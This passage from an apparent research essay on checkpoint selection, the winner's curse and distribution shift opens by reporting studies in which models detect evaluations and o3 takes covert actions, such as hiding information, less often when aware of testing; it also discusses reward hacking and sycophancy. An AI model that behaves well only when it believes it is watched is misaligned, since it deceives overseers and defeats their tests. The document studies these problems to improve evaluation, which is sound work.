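Models could already tell tests from real use to some extent in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts of both and asked them to identify the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both recognised tests more easily when the transcripts showed an agent at work, as many of the most important alignment tests do.

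In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests unlike the training tasks, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers changed that reasoning to make the model more aware of being tested, and more common when they made it less aware.

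Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests. How much is unknown, because nobody can observe the rate of covert actions in real use in the same way. The result also does not show that models with better test scores behave worse in real use, because a gap between tests and real use need not change how models rank.

### Where good behaviour carries over

Other results count against the pessimistic view. Even if the model's awareness that it was being tested explains part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%, the training changed its behaviour in many situations the training did not cover. Anthropic's team found three remedies for the misbehaviour that remained in agentic tasks after chat-style training: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last remedy worked even though the model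 still cheated, which suggests that the broader misbehaviour came from what the model learned about its own conduct rather than from the cheating itself.

Scores on tests of closely related behaviour can also correlate. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests in tasks with tools, and the jailbreak test measures it in single answers, so refusal seems to carry over between those two settings. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The other two benchmarks in that comparison measured different behaviour, and neither predicted resistance to jailbreaks.

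Africa and Mani found that the same training can improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. They took 108 models that had been fine-tuned to misbehave in a specific way and trained them further with seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. With the best methods, reward hacking fell in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and rose in most of the others.

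They suggest that training for consistency removes misbehaviour that appears only under some wordings of a prompt but strengthens misbehaviour that is already stable. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers, without selecting high-scoring ones, accounted for much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Selection was not the main cause, though selection and refinement contributed to the rise in sycophancy. A developer who tracked only reward hacking would have seen a clear improvement in most of these runs and missed the models that had become more sycophantic.

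## How to choose a checkpoint

The checkpoint with the highest test score is usually better than average, but its score tends to overstate its true accuracy. Every test has a limited number of items, so each checkpoint's score falls somewhat above or below its true accuracy, and choosing the highest score favours checkpoints whose scores fell above. Statisticians call this the **winner's curse**. It occurs even when the test data come from the same source as the data the model will be used on.

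### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose a developer is choosing among 20 checkpoints whose true in-distribution accuracies average 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and tests each on a separate set of 1,000 items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives formulas for this kind of choice.

1. A score on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points.
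2. Luck and true differences together give the scores a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.95²), or 1.07 points.
3. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be 1.87 × 1.07 = 2.0 points better than average.
4. True differences account for 0.5² / 1.07², or 22%, of the variance in the scores. On average, the same share of the winner's lead is real, which is 0.44 points.

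Suppose true OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner's real lead of 0.44 points is 0.87 standard deviations of ID accuracy, so its expected OOD accuracy differs from the average by 0.87 × 3 × r points, where r is the correlation between true ID and OOD accuracy. Choosing the winner raises expected OOD accuracy by about 2.35 points if r is 0.9 and lowers it by about 1.3 points if r is −0.5.

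A better ID test makes both effects larger.

| ID test | Apparent lead | Real lead | OOD change, r = 0.9 | OOD change, r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different items for each checkpoint | 2.00 | 0.44 | +2.35 | −1.31 |
| The same 1,000 items for every checkpoint | 1.38 | 0.63 | +3.40 | −1.89 |
| 10,000 different items for each checkpoint | 1.09 | 0.80 | +4.32 | −2.40 |

The middle row assumes that, for a typical pair of checkpoints, exactly one of the two is right on 6% of the items. Testing every checkpoint on the same items helps because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores and so doesn't favour any checkpoint. When r is negative, a more precise ID test does more harm because it more reliably identifies the checkpoint with the highest true ID accuracy. Adding candidates mostly increases the part of the lead that is due to luck. With 100 checkpoints instead of 20, the apparent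 lead in the top row grows to 2.7 points, but the real lead grows only to 0.6.

These figures assume that true accuracies and test errors are normally distributed, that the errors are independent of one another and of the true accuracies, and that OOD accuracy changes linearly with ID accuracy. These assumptions hold only roughly for checkpoints from one run. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so 20 checkpoints offer less choice than 20 independent models. If OOD accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls, a single correlation describes the run badly. The figures are also averages, so any one choice can be much better or worse.

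Reusing a small test many times makes the overstatement much larger. Hu and Tang studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions in a similar way, by starting it from its best earlier result. With 16 questions, the measured gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These experiments selected instructions rather than weights, but choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint has the same statistical effect.

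Retesting the top-scoring checkpoint on fresh ID data corrects for luck in its first score, but does not show whether it performs worse after a distribution shift. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an analyst uses a predictive model to choose a treatment. The data contain no noise, and the analyst uses separate data to choose the treatment and to check it. The chosen treatment still does far worse than predicted because the model is wrong about the treatment that looks best.

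### Which data to choose on

Developers can reduce this problem by comparing checkpoints on data closer to what the model will be used on. DomainBed, the software Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare training methods, includes three selection rules. All three are designed for training data from several sources, such as different hospitals or styles of picture.

- **Validation on the training sources** sets aside part of each source and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the combined set. It needs no extra data or training, but it assumes that the target data resemble the training data.
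- **Leaving one source out** trains a model without one source, tests it on that source, and repeats this for each source. The developer chooses the settings with the best average and retrains on everything. This assumes that the target differs from the training sources in much the same way as they differ from one another. It needs several sources and an additional training run for each, and it selects training settings rather than one finished checkpoint.
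- **Validation on the target** chooses the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target. It is the most direct method, but it requires labels that developers often lack.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider validation on the target a fair way to compare methods, because the target is supposed to be unknown. They included it as a reference and limited it to 20 evaluations on the target, one for the final checkpoint of each set of training settings. The table gives OOD accuracy for ordinary training.

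| Dataset | Training sources | Leaving one source out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| PACS (pictures in different styles) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Average of all seven datasets | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

On the other four datasets, the three rules gave results within one point of each other. Leaving one source out did worst overall, although it seems the most realistic test of how a model will handle a new source. Most of its shortfall comes from Coloured MNIST, without which the averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. Coloured MNIST has only three sources, so with one as the target and another left out, each trial model trains on a single source. It learns one relation between colour and label and is then tested on a different one, sometimes the reverse. The poor result is therefore weak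 evidence against the rule when a developer has many varied sources.

The selection rule can also hide the benefit of a training method. Invariant risk minimisation trains a model to use features whose relation to the label is the same in every training source. On Coloured MNIST, its accuracy was 51.8% when models were selected by validation on the training sources, slightly below ordinary training. When models were selected by validation on the target, its accuracy was 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. The search had produced a more robust model, but selection by ID score missed it.

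Even a few target labels can help more than a large ID test if OOD accuracy varies a lot. In the example with 20 checkpoints, suppose average OOD accuracy is 70%. Choosing on 200 labelled target items then gives an expected real gain of about 3.8 points, and choosing on 1,000 gives about 5.0. Both gains exceed the 2.35 points from 1,000 ID items at a correlation of 0.9, and neither depends on that correlation. In DomainBed, the average gain was smaller, at 1.9 points over validation on the training sources.

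A model chosen for one target may not suit another. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy rises when researchers choose settings on the target rather than on ID data. On one group of photographs, the gain was 1.26 points when they could choose separately for each of three targets, but 0.72 when one choice had to serve all three. Across four such groups, requiring one choice for three targets cut the gain by 35% to 79%. Yu and colleagues treat the gain as information leaking from the test, but some of it may be a real benefit of fitting the model to its target, which is desirable if the developer knows where the model will be used. For a model that will be used in many unknown situations, choosing on several targets at once is safer.

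### Averaging weights along a run

A developer with no target data can make OOD accuracy less erratic. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, found that OOD accuracy swung widely from one checkpoint to the next while ID accuracy hardly changed. They therefore kept a running average of the weights. If θₖ stands for the weights after step k, and averaging starts at step t₀, the averaged model at step t has weights

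(θ at t₀ + … + θ at t) / (t − t₀ + 1).

The developer scores the averaged models on ID data and keeps the best of them.

Averaging checkpoints can help. Suppose a model predicts a class from the sign of core + w × background. The core feature is +1 for a given picture, and w swings between 0.4 and −0.4 during training. In ID data the background has a strength of 0.5, so the total is 1.2 or 0.8 and the prediction is always right. After a shift, the background has a strength of 3. The total is then 2.2 at one checkpoint and −0.2 at the next, so the prediction changes even though both checkpoints have the same ID score. Averaging the two checkpoints gives w = 0, so the total is 1 both before and after the shift.

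On the wildlife-camera images, Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation between ID and OOD accuracy within a run.

| Camera location used as the target | Ordinary checkpoints | Averaged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Some of the increase in rank correlation may occur because averaging smooths both curves. Two curves that rise steadily have a high rank correlation even if neither helps much in choosing between neighbouring checkpoints. The gain in accuracy is more direct evidence. Averaging raised OOD accuracy from 64.0% to 66.5% over five datasets. In separate experiments without a shift, it raised accuracy on PACS from 94.4% to 96.8%.

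Averaging makes it easier to decide where to stop within a run, but not which run to keep. Across independently trained models, the ID score still predicted OOD accuracy poorly. Arpit and colleagues avoided that choice by combining the predictions of averaged models from several runs. This raised OOD accuracy to 68.0%, but it requires running all those models for every prediction.

An earlier method, *SWAD* (2021), uses validation loss to decide which stretch of training to average. It reached 66.9%, slightly more than the simple running average, but has three more settings to tune. Yu and colleagues found that SWAD ranked first among ten methods regardless of how they pretrained the networks. All these results, like the earlier ones for WiSE-FT, come from image classifiers.

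### Which score to use for language models

For language models, developers also have to decide what to score. They can measure loss on example answers, the share of tasks the model completes, or something that predicts how well it will do after further training. The best checkpoint often depends on which measure they use.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, examined the common practice of choosing the best model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for reinforcement learning (RL). They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics. In one setting, the score after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Training for more passes over the same examples often raised the SFT score, but RL then improved the model less. Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect.

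Two proposed replacements for the SFT score are loss on held-out worked solutions and **pass@64**, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. A sharp rise in the loss suggests that the model has fitted its training examples too closely. To see how pass@64 can differ from the ordinary score, suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 40% of the time. A has the better ordinary score, 50% against 40%, but its pass@64 is also 50%, while B's is almost 100%. RL can therefore reinforce correct answers from B on every problem.

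The table gives the rank correlation between the result each measure predicted and the actual result after RL.

| What varied during SFT | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
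| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

The ordinary SFT score was still a useful guide, since all its correlations are clearly positive. The replacements were better, but held-out loss cannot fairly compare models trained on different datasets, and pass@64 requires at least 64 answers to every problem. Kang and colleagues also took the best score from several RL runs and checkpoints as each model's final result, which makes those results somewhat optimistic. They tested only mathematics, so their work shows how to predict the results of the next stage of training but doesn't show how to predict behaviour in other subjects.

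Loss was a poor guide for agents, which complete tasks in several steps. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using demonstrations from a stronger model. Loss on unseen demonstrations was lowest after the first pass through the data in 10 of 11 runs, but the share of questions answered correctly peaked after the third pass or later. Choosing by loss would have reduced that share by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9.

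Those losses are slightly overstated, because the researchers compared each low-loss checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores. One run's scores after each pass were 45.4%, 49.3%, 51.7%, 51.1%, 51.7%, 52.1% and 51.8%, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The first checkpoint is clearly worse than the later ones, but the last five are too close to tell which is best.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same conflict for shifted tasks. The researchers trained a model on easy household chores in a text-based simulation and tested it on easy and hard ones. Validation loss usually began to rise within a few passes through the training data, while success on both could keep improving much later. But some late checkpoints were suddenly much worse, so training for as long as possible was not a safe rule either.

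The simplest alternative is to keep the final checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared this with three selection rules in 60 runs on mathematics, using about 300 validation examples. The agreement rule, which needs no labels, keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer across all the run's checkpoints. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed their method before training 12 new models on common-sense questions, with 1,024 validation questions. The table shows the change in accuracy on independent test items, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

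| Selection rule | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Lowest loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy or agreement did not clearly beat using the final one, and choosing by loss did worse. The researchers also split a test set in two and chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so almost all of its apparent advantage was luck.

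The question-answering runs fit this result. In the twelve runs that used only full demonstrations, the final checkpoint scored within 1.2 points of the best one, less than the margin of error. A modest validation set is therefore enough to rule out a bad checkpoint but rarely enough to identify the best of several good ones. The final checkpoint is a sensible default for short runs whose planned length is suitable, but it is riskier for long or repetitive training.

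### A procedure for alignment

Developers choosing a language model for its alignment rarely have labelled examples of the situations that worry them most. The procedure below makes them less reliant on any one score. It is based on findings from image classifiers and from language models trained on narrow tasks, so its value for alignment is an inference.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
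|---|---|---|
| Require a minimum ID score, but do not rank by it | Behaviour that gets worse as the ID score rises | Some ID performance, and more candidates to test |
| Use several separate shifted tests | Good behaviour under only one kind of shift | Building the tests and grading the answers |
| Compare the worst results as well as the averages | Serious failures hidden by a good average | Larger tests, and labels for each group of cases |
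| Test the chosen checkpoint on fresh items | The winner's curse | Items that nobody may use for selection |
| Keep a record of rejected checkpoints | Repeated selection that outsiders cannot see | Storage, and disclosure of poor results |

**The minimum score** should be high enough to exclude incompetent models, which can look safe because they fail at harmful tasks. Developers should set it before they see the scores. In the example with 20 checkpoints, a minimum of 88% would keep most of them, and developers would then use the shifted tests to choose among those. This would lose little ID performance, because most of the ID winner's two-point lead was luck. But running five shifted tests of 500 prompts each on 20 checkpoints produces 50,000 answers to grade.

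**Separate shifted tests** might cover work with tools, long conversations and unfamiliar temptations. The developer should keep their scores apart, because a combined score can hide a drop in one of them. More tests also bring more false alarms. If a good checkpoint has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests by bad luck, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The developer should therefore run a larger test of the same behaviour before rejecting a checkpoint that fails.

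**Worst results** matter because an average can improve while results on a large part of the data get worse, as OODSelect showed for image classifiers. Suppose checkpoint A misbehaves in 1% of cases on each of five tests, while checkpoint B misbehaves in 0.5% of cases on four tests and 2.5% on the fifth. B has the better average, 0.9%, but in the situation covered by the fifth test, a user faces two and a half times the risk with B as with A. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing image classifiers by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy caused a significant loss of performance.

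The worst result is also the most affected by bad luck. If a checkpoint's true failure rate is 2% on each of ten 200-prompt tests, its worst observed rate will average about 3.6%. Comparing worst results fairly requires large tests of equal size.

**Fresh tests** should come only after the developer has chosen a checkpoint. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points takes a few hundred questions. Questions kept for a fresh test also can't be used to improve the choice. With 16 questions in total, choosing on half and confirming on the other half led to final gains 1.6 points smaller than choosing on all 16, though that difference could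 be due to chance.

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may also identify fresh prompts in the same style as tests, so at least some of the fresh prompts should resemble real use as closely as possible.

A record of rejected checkpoints shows how many attempts preceded a success, which people need to know to judge how much luck was involved. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* is a good example, since it publishes the score of every checkpoint considered in its question-answering runs. The record also lets a developer plot its own models' in-distribution scores against their scores on shifted data and see whether the second rises or falls as the first increases. If a new kind of misbehaviour appears after release, a developer that saved the weights can check whether an earlier checkpoint avoided it.

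### How shifted tests wear out

A shifted test stops giving independent evidence once developers use it to choose checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint misbehaves in 2% of relevant situations, which the developer considers unacceptable. If passing requires no failures on 100 new prompts, the checkpoint has a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests up to 20 equally bad checkpoints, each on 100 new prompts, until one passes, the chance that one will pass is 94%. With 500 prompts per test, that chance falls below 0.1%.

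Another problem with reusing the same prompts is that each result can influence the next training run. A developer might add training examples that resemble the failed prompts, or avoid settings that did badly. The test results then shape the model even though nobody trained on the test itself. Yu and colleagues point out that this can happen before an experiment officially begins, if researchers use earlier test results to decide which settings to try.

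Developers can slow overfitting to the final tests by limiting how often anyone sees the results, as DomainBed does by allowing 20 looks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each reported score, which makes it harder to adapt to particular test items but also harder to detect small improvements. A separate team could hold the tests and report only whether a checkpoint passed, although developers would still learn something about the tests after enough attempts.

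Developers eventually need to replace their tests. New prompts of a familiar kind can show whether earlier scores were due to luck or to training that had adapted to particular prompts. To find out whether good behaviour extends further, developers need kinds of situation that they did not use to train or choose the model.
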